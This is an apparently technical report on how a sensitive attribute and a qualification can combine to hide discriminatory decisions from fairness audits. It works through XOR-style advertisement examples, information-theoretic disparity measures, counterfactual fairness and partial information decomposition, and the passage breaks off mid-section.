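# Masked disparity: how a sensitive attribute and a qualification can jointly hide unfair decisions from an audit

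## What a fairness audit tests, and the pattern it can miss

A fairness audit checks whether a decision rule treats groups of people differently. The rule may be software or a human procedure, used to decide on matters such as loans, jobs or release before trial. The auditor takes a record of decisions, splits it by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, and compares the groups. One much-discussed case is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of violent crime. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of Broward County, Florida, that found a racial disparity in its scores. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk.

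Comparing the groups reveals a disparity of that sort, but masked disparity is harder to find. A lender might favour men at one branch and women at another, yet approve the same share of each sex overall because the two gaps cancel. Researchers use the term in both a causal sense, about whether the sensitive attribute influenced the decision, and a statistical sense, based on synergy, which is the information that two variables carry only in combination. Percentages are enough to describe the underlying pattern.

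In this report, Z is the sensitive attribute, Ŷ is the decision (1 if favourable, 0 if not), and W is a second variable that combines with Z, such as a qualification or the branch where a person applied.

### The tests

Statistical parity holds when a rule gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and group fairness among the other names for statistical parity, and warns that this criterion is particularly easy to game. Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so auditors usually allow some difference. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lets the two probabilities differ by at most a tolerance ε, which the auditor fixes beforehand.

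American employment regulators have long used a ratio instead of a difference. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group:

lowest selection rate ÷ highest selection rate ≥ 0.8

The rule comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), under which enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact" and a higher one as no such evidence. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on very few applicants. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" provision, if the selection process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to examine its separate components, so a good overall ratio tends to end the inquiry.

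The rule's legal standing changed in 2026. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions to other agencies from within the US Justice Department, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims over unequal outcomes are still possible, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. A later National Law Review article reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, expected to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive portions of the Guidelines, effective in January 2027.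 The ratio is still a convenient measure, whatever its legal status.

Neither of these tests takes account of anything except group membership. Conditional statistical parity does. It holds when, among people who are alike on some legitimate factor W, the rule gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, W = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, W = w), for every value w

In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a court should detain black and white defendants at equal rates when they have the same number of prior convictions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) credits the definition to Kamiran and colleagues, who in 2013 wanted to separate explainable discrimination from illegal discrimination. It describes a factor as legitimate if it has an ethical or legal justification, which leaves room for argument over which factors qualify.

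Conditional parity does not guarantee statistical parity. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women hold a licence, and an employer interviews everyone with a licence and nobody without one. Men and women with the same licence status are treated the same, yet men get interviews at twice the rate. Masking concerns the reverse failure, in which the overall rates are equal but the rates within each level of the qualification differ.

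### Measuring dependence in bits

A difference in rates has a sign, and signed quantities can cancel. Information theory supplies a measure of dependence that has no sign. Its starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty in a variable:

H(Ŷ) = −Σ P(ŷ) log₂ P(ŷ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The function h(p) gives the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. A fair coin has h(0.5) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has less, h(0.7) = 0.881 bits, because a guess of "heads" is right more often than not. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

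Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|Z)

Here H(Ŷ|Z) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once the auditor knows the person's group. The measure, called the marginal disparity, is symmetric, so it also measures how much the auditor can learn about the group from the decision. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and Ŷ are independent, which for a yes-or-no decision is the same as statistical parity.

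Conditional mutual information repeats the calculation separately at each level of W and averages the results, weighting each level by its share of the population:

I(Z;Ŷ|W) = Σ P(w) I(Z;Ŷ|W = w)

This is the local disparity. The terminology follows Hamman and Dutta (2023), whose *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* studies models that several institutions train together without pooling their data. Their second variable is the institution, and they call the marginal quantity "global". They prove that local disparity is zero if and only if statistical parity holds at every institution. This is because every term in the sum is zero or positive, so a gap in favour of men at one level cannot offset a gap in favour of women at another. But averaging can still dilute a gap. With two groups, a level of W that holds 1% of the population can add at most 0.01 bits,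 no matter how large the gap there is.

### An advertisement that passes

Suppose an employer advertises a job online. The system that places the advertisement shows it to 70% of skilled men, 30% of unskilled men, 30% of skilled women and 70% of unskilled women. There are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of each sex is skilled, so sex is independent of skill. In a population of 1,000, the counts are as follows.

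| Group | People | Saw the advertisement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled men | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Unskilled men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All men | 500 | 270 | 54% |
| Skilled women | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Unskilled women | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All women | 500 | 230 | 46% |

The overall gap is 8 percentage points, within a tolerance of 10, and the ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85, which clears the four-fifths threshold. (The threshold serves only as a yardstick here, since the Guidelines do not count recruitment as a selection procedure.) Within each level of skill the gap is 40 points. It favours men among the skilled and women among the unskilled, and the overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

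0.6 × (+40) + 0.4 × (−40) = +8 points

The audit's result depends on the share of people who are skilled as well as on the rule. With the same four percentages, the advertisement passes the four-fifths threshold whenever that share is between about 36% and 64%. If 70% of people were skilled, 58% of men and 42% of women would see the advertisement, and the ratio would be 0.72, below the threshold.

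The marginal disparity takes one step. Half of the 1,000 people saw the advertisement, so H(Ŷ) = 1 bit. Among men the entropy is h(0.54) = 0.9954, and among women h(0.46) is the same. Hence

I(Z;Ŷ) = 1 − 0.9954 ≈ 0.005 bits

For the local disparity, start with the skilled. Half of them saw the advertisement, which again gives 1 bit, and the entropy that remains once sex is known is h(0.7) = h(0.3) = 0.8813. The difference is 0.1187 bits. The unskilled give the same figure with the sexes reversed, so

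I(Z;Ŷ|W) = 0.6 × 0.1187 + 0.4 × 0.1187 ≈ 0.119 bits

Someone who knows only that a person saw the advertisement can guess the person's sex correctly 54% of the time by guessing that they are a man. Someone who also knows that the person is skilled can guess correctly 70% of the time, even though skill alone gives no information about sex.

The local figure is about 26 times the marginal one, while the gap behind it is only five times as large. For small gaps, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a figure in bits can look more reassuring than it should. Hamman and Dutta prove a bound that helps with the translation. If α is the share of people in one of the two groups, then

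gap ≤ √(0.5 × I(Z;Ŷ)) ÷ 2α(1 − α)

With information measured in natural units (one bit is 0.693 natural units), the bound for the advertisement is 8.0 points overall and 40.6 points within each skill level, very close to the true gaps of 8 and 40.

A local disparity suggests masking when it is well above the marginal disparity, not merely when it is large. If the system showed the advertisement to 70% of all men and 30% of all women, the local disparity would still be 0.119 bits, but the marginal disparity would be 0.119 bits too, so any audit would detect the disparity.

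An auditor might still flag the 8-point gap. Among 1,000 people it is about two and a half standard errors, which is statistically significant and can therefore matter under the Guidelines even though the gap is small. But the auditor would then report a modest advantage for men, which poorly describes a system that shows the job to fewer than half as many unskilled men as unskilled women. Equalising the overall rates for men and women would not help much either. Suppose the employer lowers both male rates by 4 points and raises both female rates by 4. Each sex then sees the advertisement exactly half the time, so the marginal disparity is zero. Skilled men still lead skilled women by 32 points, however, unskilled women lead unskilled men by 48, and the local disparity falls only from 0.119 to 0.114 bits. A repair within skill levels, such as the one that Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute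 to Kamiran, equalises the rates at each level while holding that level's total fixed. Here it would show the advertisement to half of every group.

These figures show who saw the advertisement, but not why. Whether sex influenced the system's choices is a causal question of the kind studied in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020).

### The exclusive-or rule

In the extreme case, where every percentage is 0 or 100, the system shows the advertisement to every skilled man and every unskilled woman, and to nobody else. If Z is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and W is 1 for an unskilled person and 0 for a skilled one, the system is applying the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, which outputs 1 exactly when its two binary inputs differ.

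| Person | Z | W | Ŷ = Z ⊕ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unskilled woman | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled man | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unskilled man | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of person are equally common, half of the men and half of the women see the advertisement. The decision alone therefore gives no information about sex, and the marginal disparity is exactly 0. But among skilled people, every man sees the advertisement and no woman does, while the reverse is true among unskilled people. Anyone who knows a person's skill and the decision can therefore infer that person's sex, so the local disparity is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued attribute. An auditor who compares only the overall rates would miss this however large the sample, because those rates are equal.

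Hamman and Dutta give a similar example with loans. Their model approves men at one bank and women at another, and rejects everyone else, so the disparity is again 0 bits globally and 1 bit locally. The global disparity is exactly zero only if the two banks have equally many customers, which they leave implicit. If 60% of people are skilled, the XOR advertisement reaches 60% of men and 40% of women. The marginal disparity rises to 0.029 bits, and the ratio between the two rates, 0.67, fails the four-fifths rule. Perfect cancellation therefore requires a balanced population as well as opposite gaps, but the 70/30 advertisement shows that imperfect cancellation can be enough to pass.

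### What a regression shows

Many auditors would reach for a regression, which estimates how the decision varies with one or more predictors. The simplest version uses the sensitive attribute alone:

Ŷ = a + bZ

With a single two-valued predictor, the coefficient b equals the difference between the two groups' rates. It is 0.08 for the 70/30 advertisement and 0 for the balanced XOR rule, so the regression repeats the statistical parity test and misses the same pattern.

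Controlling for skill does not fix this. In the model Ŷ = a + bZ + cW, the coefficient on sex is still 0.08, and the coefficient on skill is 0 because half of the skilled and half of the unskilled saw the advertisement. The model fits a single gap between the sexes for all skill levels, and the best-fitting value is the weighted average of the actual gaps, +40 and −40 points. An analyst who takes the small coefficient as evidence that equally skilled men and women fare alike is mistaken, even though the coefficient is calculated correctly.

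An interaction term, the product of the two predictors, lets the gap differ from one level to the other:

Ŷ = a + bZ + cW + dZW

For the advertisement, the fitted values are a = 0.3, b = 0.4, c = 0.4 and d = −0.8. The gap between men and women is b, or +40 points, among the skilled and b + d, or −40 points, among the unskilled. The same equation fits the XOR rule exactly, since Z ⊕ W = Z + W − 2ZW. The interaction coefficient of −2 has the largest possible magnitude.

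The method works only if the data include W and the analyst thinks to multiply it by Z. The product of sex and an irrelevant variable, such as whether a person was born in an odd or even month, would have a coefficient of zero in the same population.

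## Masked disparity: when a qualification hides the use of a sensitive attribute

A decision causally depends on sex if the same person would have received a different decision had they been the other sex. The disparity is masked when another factor hides some or all of that effect in the overall rates.

### A retailer that covers its tracks

The idea comes from research on privacy. In 2012 the American retailer Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, and marketing baby products to them. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical retailer that hides the same practice by also sending the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who pay too little attention to the shop to ever look at them. Suppose that half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at advertisements.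 If the retailer picks the pregnant customers who look and the other customers who do not, half of each group receives the advertisement. This is the XOR rule again, and Datta and colleagues call it masked proxy use.

Their test for proxy use requires access to the program. A program has proxy use of pregnancy if one of its intermediate steps meets two conditions. First, the step's result and pregnancy must predict each other. Second, changing the result while everything else stays fixed must be able to change the output. In the retailer's program, the step is a check for purchases such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. The check matches pregnancy and affects who receives the advertisement, so the program has proxy use even though its outputs are unrelated to pregnancy.

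The prediction has to work in both directions because a long purchase history can predict almost anything. Without that condition, a rule that used some irrelevant part of the history would count as using pregnancy. Real models rarely meet either condition perfectly, so Datta and colleagues grade both on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave people to judge whether a particular proxy use is inappropriate. For example, a lender might be allowed to consider income even if it is a proxy for health.

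They also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements at once, because the effect of a proxy can disappear when functions are combined. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, which an auditor often cannot see.

### A causal model of the decision

In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to rules whose code the auditor cannot read. Two of the five researchers, Anupam Datta and Piotr Mardziel, had also worked on the privacy paper. The same five refined their definitions in a longer paper, *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, completed in 2021. The definitions below follow that version.

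The researchers use a structural causal model in place of the program's code. The model has one equation for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and from unobserved latent factors. The latent factors are independent of one another, and no chain of causes loops back on itself. They also assume that none of the features causes the sensitive attribute, which is reasonable for an attribute fixed at birth.

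Because there are no loops, the equations can be substituted into one another until only Z and the latent factors remain. Let U stand for all the latent factors except those that determine Z. Then every feature is a function of Z and U, and so is the decision:

Ŷ = h(Z, U), with U independent of Z

U contains everything relevant to the decision that sex did not shape. It does not have to match any column in the auditor's data. Suppose an interview score is X = Z + U, where U is ability and interviewers give every man an extra point. The score is not part of U because sex affects it.

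Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017, requires that the decision stay the same when Z changes and U does not. Under their original definition, one takes every value of the latent factors that could have produced a person's record, changes the person's sex in the model, and recomputes the decision. The probability of each outcome must not change.

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* proves that the two versions are equivalent, so opposite changes cannot cancel under that wording. A deterministic rule gives everyone with the same record the same decision. The probabilities therefore stay the same after the change of sex only if every possible value of U still leads to that decision.

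A firm that ranks candidates by the interview score violates counterfactual fairness. A firm that subtracts Z from the score satisfies it, because only ability remains. But the corrected program uses each candidate's sex in the calculation, so it has proxy use under the 2017 test. That test covers any use of sex within the program, while counterfactual fairness concerns only the net effect of sex on the decision.

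### Splitting the total into visible and masked parts

The total disparity is I(Z;(Ŷ,U)), the information about sex that someone could extract from the decision and all the latent factors together. The chain rule of information theory breaks this into steps: a pair of variables carries the information in the first, plus whatever the second adds once the first is known. Taking U first gives

I(Z;(Ŷ,U)) = I(Z;U) + I(Z;Ŷ|U) = I(Z;Ŷ|U)

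since U is independent of Z. And because Z and U together fix the decision, the total also equals H(Ŷ|U), the uncertainty about the decision that remains when everything except sex is known. It is zero exactly when the rule is counterfactually fair.

When the decision is yes or no and there are equal numbers of men and women, the total is the share of people whose decision would change if their sex changed. Each of these people contributes 1 bit and everyone else contributes nothing, because only for these people is the decision as uncertain as a coin toss until their sex is known.

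The visible disparity is the marginal disparity, I(Z;Ŷ). The masked disparity is the total minus the visible part. To see that it cannot be negative, apply the chain rule again with the decision first:

I(Z;(Ŷ,U)) = I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;U|Ŷ)

Subtracting I(Z;Ŷ) from both sides leaves

masked disparity = I(Z;U|Ŷ)

This is a conditional mutual information, so it is never negative. The hidden disparity arises because sex and the latent factors, which are independent in the whole population, can become dependent among people who received the same decision.

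The clearest case is the balanced XOR advertisement, Ŷ = Z ⊕ U, where Z is sex and U is skill. Changing anyone's sex would reverse their outcome, so the total disparity is 1 bit. The visible disparity is 0, so the whole bit is masked.

Here the masked disparity equals the local disparity minus the marginal disparity, because the recorded qualification W is the whole of U. More generally, *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* proves that if W depends only on U, the local disparity cannot exceed the total disparity. So if the local disparity is larger than the marginal disparity, there must be some masked disparity in the causal sense. This is not guaranteed if sex influenced W.

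The 70/30 advertisement shows why the causal model matters. The system shows the advertisement to only some skilled men, so something other than sex and skill must also affect its choices. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each person and shows the advertisement to a skilled man if the number is below 0.7. It might show the advertisement to a skilled woman if the number is below 0.3. Changing a skilled person's sex would then change the outcome only if their number was between 0.3 and 0.7, which is true of 40% of skilled people. Alternatively, it might show the advertisement to a skilled woman if the number is above 0.7. Changing sex would then reverse the outcome for every skilled person.

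If the system treats unskilled people the same way but with the sexes swapped, the total disparity is 0.4 bits under the first design and 1 bit under the second. Both designs produce the same percentages, and so the same marginal and local disparities. An auditor with only those records could not tell how many people's outcomes depended on their sex.

### Partial masks

A mask can also hide part of the disparity. Suppose a firm gives each applicant a score

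Ŷ = Z + U₁ + U₂

where U₁ is coding ability, U₂ is general knowledge, and an aptitude test unfairly adds a point for applicants with Z = 1. All three terms are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of one another. Anyone who knew U₁ and U₂ could subtract them from the score and recover Z, so the total disparity is 1 bit. The score alone reveals less:

| Score | Share of applicants | Proportion with Z = 1 | Uncertainty left about Z (bits) |
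|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

The average uncertainty left is ¾ × h(1/3) = 0.689 bits. The visible disparity is therefore 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits, and the masked disparity is 0.689 bits. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* derives this visible figure but later prints 0.5 bits for the same sum, which is the correct value for Z + U₁. Each additional factor hides more of the disparity. Adding a third, U₃, lowers the visible part to 0.219 bits.

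In this example, however, nothing cancels. Applicants with Z = 1 score one point higher, both on average and at every combination of ability and knowledge, so an auditor who compared average scores would notice the gap. The other factors only make it harder to guess an individual's group from the score.

The same is true of some yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an employer hires every qualified man and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. Half of the men and none of the women get jobs, so any audit would catch it. But the total disparity is 0.5 bits and the visible disparity is 0.311, so 0.189 bits are still masked. A positive masked disparity therefore does not prove that an audit would miss the unfairness. An audit could miss it when the visible disparity is close to zero and the masked disparity is not.

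The 2020 definition gives this employer a different total. Dutta and colleagues listed the decision that a person of a given sex would receive under each possible value of U, and measured how much the whole list reveals about sex. If the attribute has two values, a single difference between the men's list and the women's reveals it completely, so the total is 1 bit however few people the difference affects. The 2021 definition weights each value of U by how common it is, which makes it a better guide to the scale of the problem.

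The researchers simulated an advertisement for a newspaper editor's job to see how the newer measure behaves when there is almost no visible disparity. The sensitive attribute was political inclination. In the training data, the advertisement went mainly to strong writers whose politics suited the newspaper. It also went to weak writers whose politics did not, so that the targeting would appear neutral. A neural network trained on these examples reproduced the choices with close to 99% accuracy. Because the researchers had written the causal model, they could calculate every component of the disparity, and almost all of it was masked. They had put the pattern into the data deliberately, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a masked rule, but not how often such rules occur.

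### The case against the balanced advertisement

The XOR advertisement reaches equal shares of men and women, so a defender could say that neither sex has a complaint. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* argues that it is clearly unfair to skilled women. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A person's skill would be the same if their sex were different.
2. With skill unchanged, a change of sex would reverse the system's choice.
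3. A person who loses an opportunity because of their sex has been treated unfairly, unless something justifies it.
4. The advertisement is valuable to skilled people and nearly worthless to unskilled people.
5. Showing the advertisement to unskilled women does not make up for withholding it from skilled women.

It follows that the system treats skilled women, who are half of all women, unfairly.

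The first premise is an assumption of the causal model, and it could be false. If girls had less access to programming lessons, for instance, sex would affect skill, and skill would no longer be part of U. The second premise is easier to check, because an auditor with access to the system could submit the same profile twice and change only the sex.

Much of the moral objection depends on the fourth premise, which the formula does not include. Suppose the system distributed free concert tickets by the same rule, and everyone valued them equally. The total disparity would still be 1 bit. Skilled women and unskilled men could each object that they would have received a ticket if their sex had been different, but women as a group would have lost nothing relative to men. The job advertisement is worse because the only women who see it cannot use it. The mismatch is even clearer in Dutta and colleagues'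 version of the example, in which an advertisement for expensive housing is shown to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes.

A committed defender of statistical parity would dispute the fifth premise, since someone who cares only about each group's share of advertisements would be satisfied by equal shares. But that position has the odd consequence that an employer could correct any shortfall of advertisements to women by sending more to women who have no use for the job.

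### When the mask is a coin flip

The disparities are the same if the system replaces skill with a fair coin flip for each person, showing the advertisement to men who get heads and women who get tails. The equation is still Ŷ = Z ⊕ U, so the total disparity is 1 bit, the visible disparity is 0 and the masked disparity is 1 bit. With the coin's result held fixed, changing any person's sex would still reverse their outcome.

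This system does not appear to wrong anyone. Every person has an even chance of seeing the advertisement, and skilled women see it as often as skilled men do. Dutta and colleagues suggest that such randomisation can be a safeguard against discrimination. A simpler lottery that shows the advertisement to everyone who gets heads would give each person the same chance. Yet total disparity is 1 bit for this system and zero for the simpler lottery, so the measure reflects the mechanism rather than people's chances.

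The argument against the original advertisement does not apply to the coin version, because a coin is unrelated to what the advertisement is worth to a person. Under the skill rule, a skilled woman has no chance of seeing the job, even though her skill is the reason she would want to see it. The information quantities cannot capture this difference, so somebody has to decide which factors may legitimately mask the sensitive attribute.

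The researchers made that decision differently in their 2020 and 2021 papers. In both, they designated some features as critical, meaning job-related in a way that can justify a disparity, and measured the non-exempt disparity, the part that those features do not justify. In 2020 they counted a mask only if it came from the critical features, and exempted masks from any other feature, treating them like coin flips. In 2021 they wanted to catch a masked disparity regardless of which feature the mask came from. The results for Ŷ = Z ⊕ U are as follows.

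| What U is | Non-exempt disparity, Dutta and colleagues | Non-exempt disparity, *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, designated as critical | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Skill, not designated as critical | 0 | 1 bit |
| A coin flip | 0 | 1 bit |

The 2020 measure handles the coin correctly but misses the skill rule if nobody has designated skill as critical. It also exempts a rule that combines sex, a critical feature and a non-critical one, as in Ŷ = Z ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃ with only U₁ critical. This is correct if U₃ is a coin, because everyone then has an even chance. But if U₃ is whether a person owns a car, the rule could reject skilled women without cars while accepting skilled men without cars, and the measure would still be zero.

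The 2021 measure flags all of these rules, but it also flags the coin flip as unfair. The researchers acknowledge this problem in their closing discussion, noting that the same equation is harmless if U is a coin and unfair if U is whether someone's income exceeds a threshold. They leave open how to let a user choose which latent factors may act as masks. Dutta and colleagues had already sketched one way to do this, a modified measure that counts masking only by latent factors the auditor lists. If the list included skill but not the coin, the modified measure would distinguish the two cases. However, the auditor must know enough about the causes of the decision to write the list.

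For a first check, the 2021 error seems more acceptable. An organisation that does randomise can produce evidence of it, but auditors may never examine a mask that the measure exempts in advance.

Both measures require a causal model, which auditors seldom have. Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, therefore emphasise unique information, which needs only observed data. This is the information about sex that the decision carries and the critical features do not. They refer readers to the 2021 paper for the harder cases, in which no observational measure has all the desired properties. Unique information cannot exceed the visible disparity, which is zero for the XOR advertisement, so it is also zero there, whether the mask is skill or a coin.

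## Measuring synergy with partial information decomposition

An auditor who has records but no causal model can still calculate the marginal disparity, I(Z;Ŷ), and the local disparity, I(Z;Ŷ|W). Masking makes the local figure the larger one, so an obvious way to measure it is to subtract:

interaction information = I(Z;Ŷ) − I(Z;Ŷ|W)

McGill introduced this quantity in 1954. (Some authors give it the opposite sign, and others call it co-information.) It is −1 bit for the balanced XOR advertisement, and a negative value indicates synergy. A positive value indicates redundancy, which is information about Z that the decision and W both carry. But the same decisions can contain both synergy and redundancy, and then the two cancel.

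Suppose a bank has four branches, two that serve only white customers and two that serve only black customers. The bank quotes white customers a low interest rate and black customers a high one. In each pair, one branch approves only men and the other approves only women. Let Z be a customer's sex and race together, W the branch, and Ŷ the rate and the approval decision together. The four combinations of sex and race are equally common, and each group is split evenly between the two branches that serve it.

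Across the whole bank, the rate reveals a customer's race and the approval reveals nothing about sex, so the marginal disparity is 1 bit. Within a branch, all customers are the same race, so the rate reveals nothing new, but the approval now reveals sex, and the local disparity is also 1 bit. The interaction information is therefore 0, the same as for a bank that ignored sex and race altogether.

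### Four parts instead of one difference

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that interaction information confounds redundancy with synergy, and proposed a way to separate them. Their partial information decomposition (PID) divides up the information that two variables, the sources, carry about a third, the target. In a fairness audit the target is usually Z, and the sources are the decision and W:

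I(Z;(Ŷ,W)) = Uni(Ŷ) + Uni(W) + Red + Syn

Uni(Ŷ) is the unique information that the decision carries and W does not, and Uni(W) is the reverse. Red is the redundancy. Syn is the synergy, which the decision and W carry only in combination. The quantities that an auditor can calculate directly are sums of these parts:

I(Z;Ŷ) = Uni(Ŷ) + Red (marginal disparity)

I(Z;W) = Uni(W) + Red

I(Z;Ŷ|W) = Uni(Ŷ) + Syn (local disparity)

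The equation for the local disparity follows from the chain rule, because the local disparity is the information the decision adds about the sensitive attribute when W is already known. Subtracting it from the marginal disparity leaves Red − Syn, so interaction information can be zero even when Red and Syn are both nonzero.

Syn is what Hamman and Dutta call masked disparity, which is the statistical sense of the term.

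In the earlier example of an advertisement that reaches 70% of all men and 30% of all women, the disparity consists entirely of unique information. For the employer who interviews only licence holders, the disparity is all redundancy, because whether someone is interviewed reveals nothing about their sex that the licence does not.

Most cases are mixtures, which are harder to measure. There are four unknown parts and only three independent equations, so ordinary information theory does not determine their sizes. We have to define one part and then solve the equations for the other three.

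Williams and Beer define redundancy by calculating, for each value of Z, how much each source reduces the surprise of learning that value. They keep the smaller amount for each value, then average these amounts. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that this does not fully capture redundancy, since two sources can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information.

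Using Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy can overstate synergy, as a second bank shows. Each of its branches also serves only one race, but the bank approves every man and rejects every woman, at a single interest rate. The decision therefore reveals an applicant's sex, and the branch reveals their race. Each source provides 1 bit about each of the four groups, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources have nothing in common. The equations then give 0 for the unique information in the decision and 1 bit for the synergy. An auditor who used this formula would report 1 bit of masked disparity, even though the bank openly rejects all women.

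### Defining unique information

Most fairness research on masking uses a different definition, which Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying unique information* (2013). It starts from the idea that unique information must be useful for something. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains it with a player called Alice, who has to prove that her variable contains information the other variable lacks.

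Suppose Alice sees only the decision, Bob sees only W, and both bet on a person's sex. If the decision contains unique information, Alice must do better than Bob on average on some bet. Her best possible winnings depend on how decisions relate to sex, and Bob's depend on how W relates to sex. Neither sees both variables, so the relationship between the decision and W doesn't affect their winnings. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend only on the pairs (Z,Ŷ) and (Z,W).

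They therefore consider every imaginary population, Q, in which those two pairs have the same distributions as in the real one. An auditor can picture two tables, one of sex against decision and one of sex against W. Every Q reproduces both tables, but the three variables may otherwise combine in any way. The unique information is the smallest local disparity in any of these populations:

Uni(Ŷ) = min I_Q(Z;Ŷ|W), over all Q that match both tables

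The smallest local disparity is an upper bound on the unique information, because the local disparity in each population is the sum of unique information and synergy. The unique information is the same in every population, since it depends only on the tables, and synergy cannot be negative. Setting the unique information equal to this minimum assumes that at least one population has no synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that nobody should be able to establish synergy from the two tables alone, because synergy depends on how all three variables combine.

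The masked disparity is what remains:

Syn = I(Z;Ŷ|W) − min I_Q(Z;Ŷ|W)

In words, it is the amount by which the real local disparity exceeds the lowest one that the two tables allow.

The search for the minimum is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also the global one. If all three variables have two values, at most two numbers are free to vary, one for each sex. Software can still miss the minimum. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, tested the optimiser in dit, an information theory package, on three sets of random distributions. It missed the true optimum by more than 0.001 bits in 24%, 26% and 65% of the distributions in the three sets, respectively. The largest error was 0.21 bits, which is more than the entire local disparity of the 70/30 advertisement.

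### Two rules worked by hand

In the balanced XOR advertisement, sex is independent of the decision and also of skill. Each of the two tables therefore has a quarter of the population in every cell. One population that matches both is an advertisement that ignores sex and skill and reaches people by the toss of a coin. Its local disparity is 0, and no population can do better, so the unique information is 0. The marginal disparity is 0 as well, which leaves no redundancy. The real local disparity is 1 bit, so

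Syn = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The second rule belongs to the employer who hires every qualified man and nobody else. If Z is 1 for a man and W is 1 for a qualified person, this is the rule Ŷ = Z AND W. Let half of each sex be qualified, with equal numbers of men and women. A quarter of all applicants get jobs, and the marginal disparity is

I(Z;Ŷ) = h(0.25) − 0.5 × h(0.5) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits

Among qualified applicants the decision reveals sex completely, and among unqualified applicants it reveals nothing. The local disparity is therefore 0.5 bits.

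To find the unique information, look for other populations with the same tables. The employer must still hire half of the men and none of the women, and half of each sex must still be qualified. The only thing left to vary is which men get the jobs. If all the jobs go to qualified men, the local disparity is 0.5 bits. If three quarters of the jobs do, it is 0.343. It reaches its minimum, 0.311, when qualified and unqualified men are equally likely to be hired. Hence

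Uni(Ŷ) = 0.311 bits

Red = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0

Syn = 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits

These figures describe what the decision and the qualification reveal about sex. Measuring how sex and qualification together determine the decision requires a different decomposition, with Ŷ as the target and Z and W as the sources.

With this target, the tables to preserve are decision against sex and decision against qualification. Everyone hired is a qualified man. Of those rejected, a third are men and a third are qualified. In reality these are different people, namely unqualified men and qualified women. But a population in which they are the same people would match both tables. In that population every man is qualified and no woman is, so anyone who knows a person's qualification learns nothing more about the decision from their sex. The unique information is therefore 0, the redundancy is 0.311 bits, and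 the synergy is

Syn = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits

The same employer with the same records thus has a synergy of 0.189 bits or 0.5 bits, depending on the target. Williams and Beer noted that their decomposition, unlike mutual information, is not symmetric. Any report of a synergy figure should therefore name the target, which is Z for masked disparity.

### A shortcut when the sensitive attribute and W are independent

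In the second calculation for the employer, where Z is the target, the redundancy was zero. This happens whenever Z and W are independent, and the proof is short. Independence means that I(Z;W) = 0. But I(Z;W) is the sum of Uni(W) and Red, and neither can be negative, so both are zero. All of the marginal disparity is then unique information, and

Syn = I(Z;Ŷ|W) − I(Z;Ŷ)

No optimisation is necessary. In the 70/30 advertisement, 60% of each sex is skilled, so the shortcut applies:

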